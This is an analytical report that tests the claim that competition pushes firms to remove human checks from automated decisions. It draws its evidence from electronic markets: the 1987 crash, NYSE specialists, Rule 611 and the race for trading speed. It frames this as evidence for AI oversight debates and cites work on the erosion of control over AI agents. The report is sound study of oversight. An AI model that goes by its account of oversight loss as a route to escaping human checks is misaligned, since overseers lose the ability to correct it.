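# Competitive pressure to remove human checks from automated decisions: the evidence from electronic markets

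## The claim, and how an electronic market works

An electronic market is an exchange where computers match buyers with sellers. For most of the twentieth century people did that work, on a trading floor or over the telephone, and somebody saw nearly every order before it became a trade. From the 1980s, trading firms, brokers and exchanges passed the work to programs. Today a program typically decides what to buy, at what price and when, and nobody looks at the individual order. The change is well documented, including in time-stamped trades, regulators' investigations and a large academic literature.

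Those records bear on an argument, made by several writers on AI risk, that competition will push companies to take people out of automated decisions even when everyone involved knows the danger. This may already be happening. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that at the companies building the most advanced AI, people review only a small part of what AI agents do, usually after other agents have made a first pass. AI agents are recent, but electronic markets provide some forty years of evidence on dropped checks, accidents and repairs.

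### The claim

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, presents the claim as a story, which he labels speculative. People at a company carefully check what its AI produces. After months or years with nothing to correct, the company drops the checks "in the name of efficiency". It then gives the AI vaguer and larger tasks, access to bank accounts, and the power to hire and fire. Companies that resist lose to companies that go along. The story contains two causes. A company might well drop a check that never catches anything even if it had no rivals, so competition matters only for companies that would rather keep their checks.

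*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) treats competition as the main pressure to remove human oversight. It expects AI systems eventually to make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and the use of resources, which would put firms with strict human oversight at a significant disadvantage, perhaps one so large that they could no longer compete. On this account, oversight could decline even if managers still believed in it, because those who kept it would run a shrinking share of the economy.

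Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) make the version of the claim closest to trading in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They argue that AI agents able to act and adapt by themselves will have an advantage over systems with a human in the loop. They give financial markets as a case where this has already happened, because competition there requires programs much faster than the people overseeing them, which leaves those people less chance to react when something goes wrong.

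This account does not yet include people's knowledge of the danger, which is clearest in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a survey by Hendrycks and two co-authors. It describes pressure to reduce human oversight "despite the potential harms". In its military example, commanders hand control of retaliation to machines while understanding that a malfunction could start a war. They would prefer that every country automated less, but they do not trust their adversaries to hold back.

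Economists call this kind of situation a prisoner's dilemma. In an example with invented numbers, two trading firms, A and B, compete for $12 million a year in profit, and each employs a person who approves orders. If both keep this check, or both remove it, they earn $6 million each. If only one removes it, that firm trades faster and earns $10 million, while the other earns $2 million. Removing the check also makes a serious error more likely. An unchecked firm's errors cost it an average of $2 million a year and cost the other firm $3 million, because a malfunctioning program moves prices for everybody in the market.

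| Yearly result, $ million | B keeps the check | B removes the check |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the check | A: 6, B: 6 | A: −1, B: 8 |
| A removes the check | A: 8, B: −1 | A: 1, B: 1 |

If B keeps its check, A earns 8 by removing its own and 6 by keeping it. If B removes its check, A earns 1 by removing its own and loses 1 by keeping it. A does better by removing its check either way, and so does B, so both end up earning 1 when they could have earned 6 by both keeping their checks. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test dilemmas for AI models, includes a scenario whose outcomes rank in the same order. In it, the strategy chief of an AI company must choose between phasing automation in and automating fully while a rival faces the same choice.

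Talking does not help the two firms much. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) makes this point in a formal model of firms that replace workers with AI. Automating a task saves a firm an amount *s*, but it also destroys an amount ℓ of customer demand, and that loss spreads over all *N* firms in the market. A firm therefore compares *s* with only ℓ/*N*. Once there are enough firms, full automation is the best choice for each of them, even where ℓ is larger than *s* and all of them lose by it. Every firm can agree that restraint would be more profitable for the group, and its own best move stays the same. The model is about wages and demand, so it is no evidence about safety checks, but the arithmetic of a spread-out harm carries over. (Economists have also modelled the race for speed in markets formally, with a similar result.)

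The trap depends on the numbers, though. In the table, the check decides who gets $4 million of business, and a firm's own errors cost it only $2 million, so each firm removes the check. Neither firm counts the $3 million that its errors cost the other. If a court or a regulator made each firm pay for all the damage it caused, removal would cost $5 million and both firms would keep the check. They would also keep it without such a rule if their own errors cost them more than $4 million. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who doubt the claim in its general form, build on this point in *AI as Normal Technology*. They write that races to the bottom on safety are common in the history of industry, and their examples include steamboats, mining and meatpacking. In their account, the races happened because companies could push the costs of poor safety onto others, and they ended once regulation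 made the companies bear those costs.

### One small trade

The explanation for why a check should be worth $4 million in a market starts with the order book, the exchange's list of standing offers to buy and sell, sorted by price. Suppose one firm, called a market maker, has posted both the best offer to buy a share, at $20.00, and the best offer to sell, at $20.02, each for 500 shares. The firm offers to buy and sell all day and makes its money from the difference between its two prices, called the spread. It has no view on whether the company is a good investment.

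An investor who wants 100 shares immediately pays $20.02 a share. A minute later, another investor sells 100 shares immediately and receives $20.00 a share. The market maker took the other side of both trades and earned two cents a share, or $2 in total. Both investors traded without having to wait for each other.

News then arrives that makes the share worth $20.10. The market maker still has 400 shares on offer at $20.02 and wants to cancel the offer. Its cancellation takes five milliseconds (thousandths of a second) to reach the exchange and take effect, a delay called latency. Firm A has seen the same news, and its order to buy takes only three milliseconds, so A gets the 400 shares at eight cents below their value. A makes $32 at the expense of the market maker, which needs sixteen of its ordinary $2 round trips to earn that back. Traders call this latency arbitrage, which means trading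 against an out-of-date price before its owner can withdraw it. High-frequency trading is trading whose profit depends on very low latency and very short holding periods.

Firm B was also after those shares, with a latency of three and a half milliseconds, and got nothing. Add a check to A's system and the result changes. An automated test of the order that takes one millisecond brings A's latency to four, and B wins the $32. A person who needs two seconds to read the order and press a key brings it to just over 2,000, by which time the offer is long gone. The market maker is no better placed to employ such a person, since every change to its prices would wait two seconds while others traded against the old ones. (Real latencies are now far shorter than these, which makes even a fast test relatively expensive.)

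### Four kinds of check

"Human oversight" covers arrangements that are very different when milliseconds matter, and the claim is much more plausible for some than for others.

The most direct human check is to have a person approve each order. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates this kind of control as the strongest and the slowest, and says it turns into rubber-stamping when the volume gets high. It fails in an electronic market because the orders are too urgent to wait for approval and there are too many for a person to read.

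A pre-trade check is an automated test of an order against limits on price, size, credit or capital before the order reaches the exchange. People set the limits but take no part at the moment of trading. The check can catch an order for ten million shares where somebody meant ten thousand, but it cannot tell whether a normal-sized order is sensible. Thousands of normal-sized orders from a faulty program may therefore all pass, unless the limits also cover the running total.

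With supervision, orders go out without waiting for approval while a person watches the stream and holds a kill switch, a control that cancels all of a system's open orders and blocks new ones at once. This adds no latency, so the example of firms A and B gives no reason to drop it. Its weakness is the supervisor's reaction time. If a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second and the supervisor needs half a minute to notice, understand and act, 30,000 orders will have gone out before the switch is used. What the switch does also matters. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of trading systems built on language models, recommends that once many agents trade the same stock, an agent that breaches a limit should halt rather than sell off its position. Forced sales by many agents at once would push the price down further.

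The last kind, a circuit breaker, is a rule that automatically stops or limits trading when a price moves past a set threshold. A market-wide circuit breaker binds every firm equally, so no trader can gain an edge by going without it. But exchanges also compete with each other, and if only one halts trading, its customers may trade elsewhere.

Strictly defined, a human check is a point at which a person must approve an automated action or can stop it in time to matter. Only approval and supervision meet this definition. The two automatic kinds still belong in this report because a broker who drops a pre-trade check to save a millisecond is responding to the incentive in the claim, and a circuit breaker can restore the time a person needs to make a decision.

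The distinction also shows where Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Hendrycks. In *AI as Normal Technology* they accept that when a person must review every action, either the reviewer becomes a rubber stamp or a less safe competitor wins. They call this an extreme form of oversight and expect other forms, including monitoring, audits and circuit breakers, to survive competition. Evidence that approval of single orders disappeared from stock markets would therefore settle very little between them and Hendrycks. Evidence of what happened to monitoring, audits and circuit breakers is more useful, because the two sides disagree about whether such checks survive.

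### Four questions for the evidence

It is hard to establish whether a human check has disappeared, because a check can stay on the organisation chart after it has stopped working. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue" among users of AI agents, who confirm so many requests that they stop paying close attention to them. A firm may also replace a person with an automated test that does the same job better, which removes the human check without the loss of safety that the claim predicts.

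A firm may drop a human check for reasons other than competition, such as to save on staff, to give customers better service, or to comply with a regulator that requires automatic execution. In the table, a monopolist would gain no business by removing the check and would lose 2 through its own errors, so it would keep the check unless the staff cost more than 2. If firms under no pressure from rivals dropped their checks at the same rate as other firms, competition would not be the explanation.

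Complacency may also explain the loss of human checks. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI systems that write and attack software, argues that overseers stop really checking a system that is usually right, and that an approval step becomes a bottleneck at machine speed, which somebody will remove. Only the second of these has much to do with competition. Machines may also become better than people at the task itself and at monitoring it, which is how *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) predicts oversight will erode.

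Accidents look foreseeable in hindsight, so evidence that the danger was known must date from before the accident. It could be a regulator's letter, an earlier accident of the same type, or an objection inside the firm. If nobody saw the danger, better information might have been enough to prevent the accident. The claim is more pessimistic, because it implies that firms would have gone ahead even if they had known about the danger.

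If a firm loses enough money after removing a human check, it should restore the check without a rule requiring it. Narayanan and Kapoor offer self-driving cars as a case where safety and commercial success went together. Waymo, which they describe as cautious, pulled ahead, while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit, which had worse safety records or laxer habits, dropped out. But they also say that Cruise fell behind in large part because it lost its licence, which was a regulator's decision. This makes the case weaker evidence that the market corrects itself. With trading accidents, too, we need to establish whether firms restored the check themselves or only because a rule required it.

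Several findings would count against the claim. One would be that firms in a fast market kept a slow check for years, with no rule requiring it, and did not lose business. Another would be that firms brought checks back after a loss of their own, before any regulator acted, and kept them once memory of the loss had faded. The claim also assumes that everyone is safer with the checks than without them, so it would count against the claim if the markets with the fewest human checks turned out to be the safest. That assumption may not hold, since Hammond and colleagues concede that a human in the loop does not guarantee control and that people bring flaws of their own, and traders panicked before they had computers. The claim could also hold for approval of each order but fail for kill switches.

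### Why markets are an unusual test

People who write about AI risk already cite markets, but mostly the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* uses it as the model for a "flash war" between automated militaries. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) treat it as a cautionary tale for an economy of AI agents, in which they think real-time human oversight will often be impossible. One crash can show how fast automated systems fail together, but it is poor evidence on why no person was in a position to stop them. Explaining that requires evidence from the decades before the crash and the years after it.

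Markets are more likely than most settings to support the claim, because traders pay directly for speed and a millisecond can decide who gets the $32. In most other work, small delays matter much less. A hospital or law firm that takes an extra minute over a decision rarely loses the patient or client to a faster rival. So even if checks disappeared from trading, they might not disappear from medicine. But if a slow check survived in a stock market without a rule requiring it, that would be strong evidence against the view that competition removes such checks everywhere.

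Losses in a market are also easy to measure. A trading firm knows what an error cost it, often to the dollar and on the same day, and investigators can rebuild the sequence of orders afterwards. This makes the history easier to study, but it also gives trading firms a reason for caution that others lack. A company whose AI agent gives slightly worse advice to a million customers may never find out how much that cost or who bore the loss.

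An exchange can also stop trading. A five-minute halt inconveniences investors, but prices are still there when trading resumes. Few automated systems can be paused so safely; an aircraft in flight, for example, cannot stop for five minutes. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) predicts that switching AI off will become more and more disruptive, and eventually impractical, as livelihoods come to depend on systems that nobody can easily unwind. If that is right, the circuit breaker, which halts trading, will be the feature of electronic markets that is hardest to copy elsewhere.

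## 1987 to 2009: automatic execution replaces traders on the floor

### The crash of 1987 and the first circuit breakers

On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large US companies, fell by 22.6%, its largest one-day fall. People still carried out the trades on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, but much of the selling came from pension funds and other institutions whose managers were following a formula sold to them as portfolio insurance.

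The formula was designed to keep a fund's value above a chosen floor. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a fund worth $100 million sets its floor at $80 million. It invests three times the $20 million difference, or $60 million, in shares and keeps the other $40 million in cash. If share prices fall by 10%, the fund loses $6 million and is worth $94 million. That is $14 million above the floor, so under the formula it can hold only $42 million in shares. It still has $54 million in shares, so it must sell $12 million of them. If prices fall further, it must sell more at whatever price it can get.

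Managers usually sold index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index, because that was quicker than selling hundreds of different shares. Heavy selling pushed the price of the futures below the value of the shares in the index. Other traders then bought the cheap futures and sold the shares, which spread the selling to the New York floor.

In January 1988, a presidential task force under Nicholas Brady, an investment banker, reported on the crash. The Brady report concluded that bad economic news had started the decline, and that portfolio insurers and a few mutual funds had then driven it further by selling without regard to price. The insurers sold about $4 billion of futures on 19 October alone. Prices had fallen by about 10% over the three previous trading days, and the insurers' formulas called for at least $12 billion of sales in response, but they had made less than $4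 billion. Other traders could work out that more sales were coming, and some sold first.

The 1987 crash fits poorly with the claim that removing people makes markets dangerous. People handled nearly every share trade and placed the futures orders that the formulas called for. Their involvement did not prevent the crash, and the delay in selling may have made Monday worse. Technology also contributed to the crash. *Equity Trading in the 21st Century*, a paper on the modern US stock market, reports that failures of the exchanges' own systems aggravated the trouble that the computer-generated strategies had caused.

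The task force recommended circuit breakers that would cover shares, futures and options together, since a halt in one market alone would send sellers to the others. In October 1988 the stock and futures exchanges introduced rules to halt trading for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points in a day, about 12% at the time, and for two hours if it fell 400.

Over the next three decades these circuit breakers stopped the market on only one day, 27 October 1997. By then the exchanges had raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points and shortened the halts, but the Dow had more than tripled, so a 350-point fall was only 4.5%. The first halt began at 2:36 pm and lasted half an hour. When trading resumed, the index fell another 200 points in about 25 minutes, which triggered the second halt and ended the day's trading. Some observers suspected that traders had rushed to sell before the second halt could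 stop them. Prices regained more than half of the loss the next day. In 1998 the exchanges switched to percentage thresholds, starting at 10%, and the next market-wide halt came in March 2020.

### The specialist

None of this changed the human check on individual orders, which in New York was the specialist's job. Each stock had one specialist, a trader who ran its auction and was also its market maker. *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market* (Hendershott and Moulton, 2007) describes how the specialist executed each trade by hand, while floor brokers could join in at the point of sale.

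A specialist who saw an order before it traded could query it if it looked like a mistake. If orders piled up on one side, the specialist could delay the opening or ask an exchange official to halt the stock. Both powers are human checks in the strict sense. Specialists also had a duty to keep trading fair and orderly, which still binds their successors, the designated market makers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor* (2020). In practice, this duty often meant buying with the firm's own money when nobody else would, but specialists' capital was small compared with the selling in October 1987.

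Traders on the floor also dealt with each other every day. Hendershott and Moulton cite models in which this discourages people from exploiting private information, because a broker who uses it against the specialist gets worse prices and less information about other orders the next time. But being on the floor also allowed abuse, since people there could see outsiders' orders before acting themselves. In 2004 five specialist firms paid more than $240 million to settle charges that they had put their own trades ahead of their customers'.

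Computers reached the floor long before they replaced the specialist. From 1976 an electronic system delivered small orders to the specialist's post. By 1999 electronic orders accounted for about half of the exchange's volume, and by June 2006 floor traders' share had fallen to little more than a fifth. These figures don't measure how many trades a person approved, because by default an electronic order still waited for the specialist. The exchange had introduced automatic execution in 2000, but only for orders with a price limit and for at most 1,099 shares, and customers had to wait 30 seconds between uses.

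The human check therefore lasted long after electronic trading began. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), trading in stocks listed on the New York Stock Exchange remained mostly manual until October 2006. In January 2005 the exchange took an average of 10.1 seconds to execute a small order that could trade at once, and it still handled 79.1% of the volume in its listed stocks. By then, trading in stocks listed on Nasdaq, its main rival, had been highly automated and spread across many competing venues for years.

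### Rule 611 and the Hybrid Market

An old rule explains much of the difference. It restricted trade-throughs, which are trades at a worse price than one displayed elsewhere. Suppose the specialist offered a share of a New York-listed stock at $20.00 and an electronic rival offered it at $20.01. Most rival venues could not simply sell at $20.01. They had to match the better price or send the buyer's order to New York, where it waited for a person to handle it and the $20.00 offer might be gone by then. Nasdaq stocks had no such rule, so traders did not have to wait for a slow quote.

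In 2005 the SEC adopted Regulation NMS, a set of rules for the national market. Its Rule 611 prohibited trade-throughs in both groups of stocks, but it protected only quotes that an incoming order could trade against immediately and automatically. If a person had to act before the $20.00 offer could trade, the rival could now ignore it and sell at $20.01. An exchange could still have people handle orders, but traders would no longer have to send orders there when it had the best price. The SEC reports that nearly everyone who commented on the change considered the protection of manual quotes seriously outdated.

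The New York Stock Exchange responded with the Hybrid Market, which it introduced stock by stock between 6 October 2006 and 24 January 2007. Automatic execution became the default, with a new limit of one million shares. The exchange removed the 30-second wait and allowed a large order to run through several price levels at once. Specialists received their own algorithms, under rules that imitated what they could previously do by hand. The finished system went further than the proposal outlined in WatersTechnology's *NYSE Strikes a Balance*, under which market orders (those with no price limit) would still have gone to the auction unless the customer asked for automatic execution.

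The exchange still relied on people in two situations. Specialists ran the opening and closing auctions by hand, and when a stock's price moved quickly out of a set range, a slow mode stopped automatic execution and returned trading to the auction. The exchange intended the slow mode as a defence against erroneous trades and sudden swings, so it had recognised the danger before any accident forced it to. Right after the introduction, automatic execution was available 98.9% of the time. In February 2007, within weeks of the last stocks joining, the exchange made the ranges less restrictive. A stock in slow mode had no protected quote, which gave the exchange a competitive motive for the change, although it may just have found some of the interruptions unnecessary. The slow mode was in use during the flash crash of 6 May 2010. From that day's events, Beunza and Millo (2015) conclude in *Blended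 Automation* that a design which keeps the floor's social structure is more resilient.

The SEC's figures for New York-listed stocks show how much changed in under five years. The first two rows compare January 2005 with October 2009, and the others compare averages for 2005 with averages for the first ten months of 2009.

| New York-listed stocks | 2005 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| New York Stock Exchange's share of volume | 79.1% | 25.1% |
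| Its average time to execute a small order | 10.1 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Shares traded per day, all venues | 2.1 billion | 5.9 billion |
| Trades per day, all venues | 2.9 million | 22.1 million |
| Average size of a trade | 724 shares | 268 shares |

The New York Stock Exchange removed the human step from order execution but still lost most of its market share. Its trading volume fell much less, because the market had almost tripled. Multiplying share by total volume gives roughly 1.7 billion shares a day at the start and 1.5 billion at the end, so rivals mainly captured the growth. The exchange's owner also captured some of it, because it had bought a fully electronic exchange in 2006. That exchange, NYSE Arca, handled 13.2% of all US share trading in September 2009, compared with 14.7% for the New York Stock Exchange.

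Approval by hand could not have come back with this many trades. Spread over a trading day of six and a half hours, 22.1 million trades are about 940 a second. Automation partly created that volume, however. Programs split large orders into small pieces because small trades had become quick and cheap, so the growth in orders was not purely an outside cause of the specialists' displacement.

### Faster trades at slightly worse prices

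Hendershott and Moulton (2011), in *Automation, speed, and stock market quality*, find that the Hybrid Market cut the time to execute a market order from ten seconds to less than one, but raised the cost of trading immediately. Their 2007 manuscript estimates this increase by comparing 500 New York stocks with 500 similar Nasdaq stocks whose trading system had not changed. Among all but the smallest fifth of companies, spreads rose by 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percent) from an average of 5.56, or almost 10%. An investor who bought $10,000 of shares and later sold them would have paid about 53 cents more.

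Hendershott and Moulton attribute the wider spreads to adverse selection, which is market makers' problem of trading with people who know more than they do, as when Firm A bought 400 shares at an out-of-date price in the previous section's example. On the old floor, a specialist could see which broker was asking and had time to reconsider a price. Under automatic execution, anyone could take the posted price in under a second, and market makers protected themselves by widening their spreads. Trades purely between people on the floor changed most. They had moved prices against the market maker less than purely electronic trades did before the Hybrid Market, but moved them more afterwards, which Hendershott and Moulton interpret as a breakdown of cooperation.

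The published paper finds that prices became more accurate after the change, with fewer movements unrelated to the value of the company. The 2007 manuscript had reported more short-lived volatility, mainly because the gap between the highest and lowest price within five minutes had grown. The later result deserves more weight, but the reversal suggests that the benefit depends on how one measures it. In both versions, the loss of the specialist's approval did little damage to ordinary trading.

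### The floor closes in March 2020

Many things changed at once in 2006, so it is hard to separate the effect of losing people from the effect of faster machines. The pandemic provided a cleaner test when the New York exchange closed its floor on 23 March 2020 and went fully electronic. About 80% of its volume was already electronic. The designated market makers carried on from elsewhere, but the market lost its floor brokers, who could no longer trade, and the contact between people in one room.

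Ringgenberg, Brogaard and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, compare New York stocks before and after the closure with stocks that had no trading floor. The closure came during a historic fall in share prices, which could have widened spreads everywhere, so this difference-in-differences design counts only the extra change in New York as an effect of the closure. They find that spreads widened and that pricing errors, the gaps between trading prices and estimated value, grew. *Not so fast, robots* (2023), a University at Buffalo press release about the study, names Nasdaq stocks as the comparison group and puts the increase in pricing errors at 2 to 6%. The floor later reopened in two different partial stages, and the researchers conclude from these that people meeting in person pass on valuable information that algorithms lack.

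The 2020 draft of the study, quoted at length in Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?*, found the strongest effects around the opening and closing auctions. *Vestigial Tails?* (Hu and Murphy, 2020) found that the closing auction got better during the same closure. Before each auction, the exchange publishes a running preview of the likely result. The orders that the preview showed as matched at 3:55 pm made up 56% of the auction's final volume when the floor was open and 84% when it was closed. The previewed price was also closer to the final price when the floor was closed. Both improvements disappeared when the floor brokers returned on 26 May.

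Their explanation is that floor brokers could enter or change orders until ten seconds before the 4 pm close, while ordinary orders had to be in by 3:50. For half of the time between those deadlines, the preview left out the brokers' orders. The two studies can both be right, since an auction can become easier to predict while the trading around it becomes more expensive. Hu and Murphy suggest that the two are linked, because the brokers' privilege may help compensate firms with floor operations for keeping spreads narrow during the rest of the day.

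A 2 to 6% change in pricing errors is a modest cost, spread over millions of trades, and the benefit that disappeared was mostly information. But the most important question for the claim about human checks is whether a person on the floor would have noticed a runaway program and stopped it. These results provide almost no evidence on that, because no such accident happened during the nine weeks.

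### Competition, regulation or a better service

According to Hendershott and Moulton, the exchange gave three reasons for the Hybrid Market: customers wanted to choose between a possibly better price in the auction and a faster electronic trade, rising volume would be easier to handle automatically, and Rule 611 would protect only fast quotes. An outsider would consider roughly the same explanations, and the evidence for them varies a good deal.

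The idea that investors were getting a cheaper service best fits the earlier steps of automation. In 2003 the exchange replaced the quotes that specialists had updated by hand with automatic ones. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* finds that spreads then narrowed, especially for large companies. But automatic execution in 2006 made trading slightly more expensive as well as faster, and the closure of the floor in 2020 also made it more expensive. Saving nine seconds matters very little to a person buying 100 shares to keep for ten years, but it matters a lot to a fund that splits an order into a thousand pieces or a firm trading several stocks at once, and such traders send far more orders.

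Regulation explains the timing. The specialist's approval survived for years alongside electronic competitors, then disappeared within two years of the adoption of Regulation NMS, which the SEC calls an important impetus for the change. The regulation cannot be the whole cause, because Nasdaq stocks had moved to automated trading years earlier, without Rule 611. Regulators had sheltered New York's manual market from competition and then stopped doing so. They also favored speed, because Rule 611 protected fast quotes but not slow ones.

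That leaves competition as the underlying pressure, and there is some direct evidence for it. Hendershott and Moulton cite a study by Boehmer, Jennings and Wei, who found that a venue receives more orders after its reported execution speed improves. The fall in the New York exchange's share of trading from 79% to 25% shows how quickly orders could move once nothing kept them there. It can't show how much the exchange would have lost by staying manual, because fees changed, new trading venues opened and high-frequency trading grew in the same years.

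Before 2005, the New York Stock Exchange made orders wait for a specialist, though no rule required it to, and kept almost four-fifths of the trading. But a rule did force its rivals to respect the specialist's prices, so the case is weak evidence that a human check can survive competition without such protection.

The closing auction is a better candidate. People kept a role there after machines had replaced them for the rest of the trading day, and in 2019 floor brokers still entered 35% of its orders by hand. Everyone in an auction trades at one price at one moment, so arriving a millisecond earlier gains nothing. Customers also seem to want the service. Kolchin reports in *The NYSE Trading Floor Reopened* that on 26 May 2020, with only a quarter of the brokers back, their special orders already made up 19.1% of the closing auction, against an earlier average of 32.9%. Hu and Murphy estimate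 that these orders brought the exchange between $52 million and $101 million in extra revenue in 2018. The auction supports the view that speed drives people out and that they can stay where speed has no value. It is weaker evidence that safety checks survive, since the brokers mainly sell flexibility.

The record up to 2009 therefore supports part of the claim. Competition removed the person who handled each order once the rules allowed it. There is less evidence that competition forced out a check everyone would have preferred to keep. Most of those who commented on the change wanted to end the protection of manual quotes, and the measured harm to ordinary trading was small.

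### Rule 611 in 2026

Rule 611 is still in force, but the SEC is close to abolishing it. The commission held a roundtable on the rule in September 2025, and on 11 June 2026 it proposed rescinding both the rule and a related restriction on quotes that match or cross another venue's. *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Order Protection Rule* (Sidley, 2026), a law firm's summary, describes this as potentially one of the most significant changes to the US stock market in two decades. Public comment closed on 17 August. *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (Gayed, 2026) reports that in October a senior SEC official said the rule would likely end in the first quarter of 2027.

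Paul Atkins, who now chairs the SEC, opposed the rule from the start. *The SEC Is Through With the Trade-Through Rule*, by another law firm, Katten, traces the proposal to his dissent more than twenty years ago. He objects that the rule encouraged new trading venues to multiply, scattering orders and making trading more complex and costly. The SEC also considers markets automated and connected enough to work without the rule. During the comment period, opponents urged the SEC not to degrade the national best bid and offer, the best prices displayed across all exchanges (Basar 2026, *SEC Urged Not to Degrade NBBO*).

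Abolition would end the legal disadvantage of slow quotes but would not restore their old protection. An exchange that had a person check orders before they traded would, for the first time, compete on the same legal terms as other exchanges, and would have to persuade brokers that the check was worth the wait.

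## 2005 to 2026: the race for speed and the attempts to slow it

When a small order took ten seconds to trade on the New York floor, nobody gained much by getting it there a millisecond sooner. Automatic execution made that millisecond valuable because an electronic exchange processes messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. Trading firms therefore began to spend heavily on being first. How much this threatened human checks depends on which firms have to race and how much they lose from a small delay.

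### A model of the race

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, describe a market for a single stock, whose value everyone can see. Investors arrive at random, and each buys or sells one share immediately. Now and then news makes the value jump, and every trading firm learns of it at the same instant. One firm acts as the market maker. The others, known as snipers, wait for a jump that leaves one of the market maker's quotes out of date. All the firms have paid for the fastest equipment available.

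| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| λ_invest | Investors arriving per minute | 9 |
| λ_jump | Price jumps per minute | 1 |
| J | Size of a jump | 10 cents |
| s | The spread, so that each quote is s/2 from the value | 2 cents (result) |
| c_speed | Cost of speed per firm per minute | 3 cents |
| N | Number of fast firms, including the market maker | 3 (result) |

After a jump larger than s/2, the market maker sends a cancellation and the snipers send orders at the same time. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so each of the N firms has a one in N chance of being first. Latency arbitrage therefore continues even when all the firms are equally fast.

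The market maker collects s/2 from each investor, and loses J − s/2 whenever a sniper gets to an out-of-date quote first. Any firm can choose either role, so in equilibrium both must pay equally well. That happens when

λ_invest · s/2 = λ_jump · Pr(J > s/2) · E[J − s/2 | J > s/2]

The left side is what investors pay per minute. On the right, Pr(J > s/2) is the probability that a jump is large enough to make a quote worth taking, and E[J − s/2 | J > s/2] is the average profit from taking such a quote. The whole right side is the value of all out-of-date quotes per minute, which is the prize in the race. A market maker loses (N − 1)/N of this prize, and each sniper wins 1/N of it. The two roles earn the same only if investors' payments equal the whole prize.

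Firms keep joining the race until a firm's share of the prize just covers what it spends on speed, which gives the second condition:

N · c_speed = λ_invest · s/2

Suppose that each minute nine investors arrive and the value jumps once, by 10 cents, and that speed costs each firm 3 cents a minute. If the market maker's quotes are 1 cent from the value, half the spread is 1 cent and the nine investors pay a total of 9 cents a minute. The jump leaves a quote 10 − 1 = 9 cents out of date, so the two sides of the first equation match. The prize is 9 cents a minute, which covers the cost of speed for three firms.

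If the cost of speed halves to 1.5 cents, the spread stays at 2 cents, because the first equation contains neither the cost of speed nor the number of firms. The same 9 cents now covers the cost of speed for six firms instead of three, so three more enter. Investors gain nothing from the cheaper technology, because everything they pay in spreads is still spent on the race for speed.

### What a check costs a racing firm

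Suppose next that the market maker adds a check that delays all its messages, so that it loses every race. It still receives 9 cents a minute from investors, but it loses the whole 9-cent prize instead of the two-thirds, or 6 cents, that a fast market maker loses.

| Cents per minute | Before speed costs | Speed costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast market maker | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Fast sniper | 3 | 3 | 0 |
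| Market maker with a check, still paying for speed | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Market maker with a check, not paying for speed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A firm that pays for speed therefore has a strong reason to drop the check, almost regardless of how long the check takes. If rivals win by microseconds (millionths of a second), a firm that runs a 100-microsecond automated test loses as many races as one that waits two seconds for a person.

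*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) extends the model to show that a market maker can keep its check, stop paying for speed and still break even, as the fast firms do. The spread that makes fast firms indifferent between quoting and sniping is also the spread at which a slow market maker earns zero profit. So in this model competition removes the check from firms that race on speed, but a market maker that keeps its check can stay in business. A sniper can't do this, because a slow sniper never wins a race.

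The example also leaves out a firm's own errors. Catching them could make the check worth its 3 cents a minute, including for firms A and B. Most of the cost of a check comes from being the only firm that has one. If a rule made all three firms run the same test, with the same delay, each would still win a third of the races and none would lose money.

### Chicago to New York

Early measurements of the race come from two products that track the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies: a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund whose shares trade in and around New York. When the futures price moves first, standing offers for the fund are briefly out of date, and a trader can buy one product and sell the other at a nearly certain profit. Budish and colleagues found that the median duration of these opportunities fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, while the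 profit on each stayed roughly constant. They estimated that this one trade was worth about $75 million a year. Competition had made the winners faster without reducing the profit available, as the first equation suggests.

People need about a fifth of a second just to react to a signal, so by 2005 the typical opportunity was already gone before anyone could have approved the order. The race of the following years could not remove a human approval step from this kind of trading, because none was feasible. But as opportunities became shorter, automated tests took up a larger share of the time available. A test that takes 5 milliseconds uses about a twentieth of a 97-millisecond opportunity but most of a 7-millisecond one.

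Trading firms spent heavily to save milliseconds. In 2010 Spread Networks opened a fibre-optic cable that ran in a nearly straight line between the Chicago and New York markets. It cost an estimated $300 million and cut the round trip from about 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links soon brought the round trip below 9 milliseconds, because signals travel faster through air than through glass. By 2021, according to Aquilina and colleagues, traders were measuring the race in microseconds and even nanoseconds. They had moved trading programs from software into hardware and put equipment on rooftops beside exchanges, and there were reports of dedicated satellite links between continents. Brokers could also save time without building anything, by sending a customer's orders to the exchange with no pre-trade checks, a practice called unfiltered access.

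### Races on the London Stock Exchange

The Chicago trade is only one pair of products, and it's hard to tell from ordinary market data how common such races are. If five firms try to buy the same offer, the order book records the one trade but not the other four attempts. Exchanges do keep those attempts in their message records. A firm whose order arrives too late gets a reply that the order expired without trading, and a market maker that tries to withdraw an offer somebody has just taken gets a rejection.

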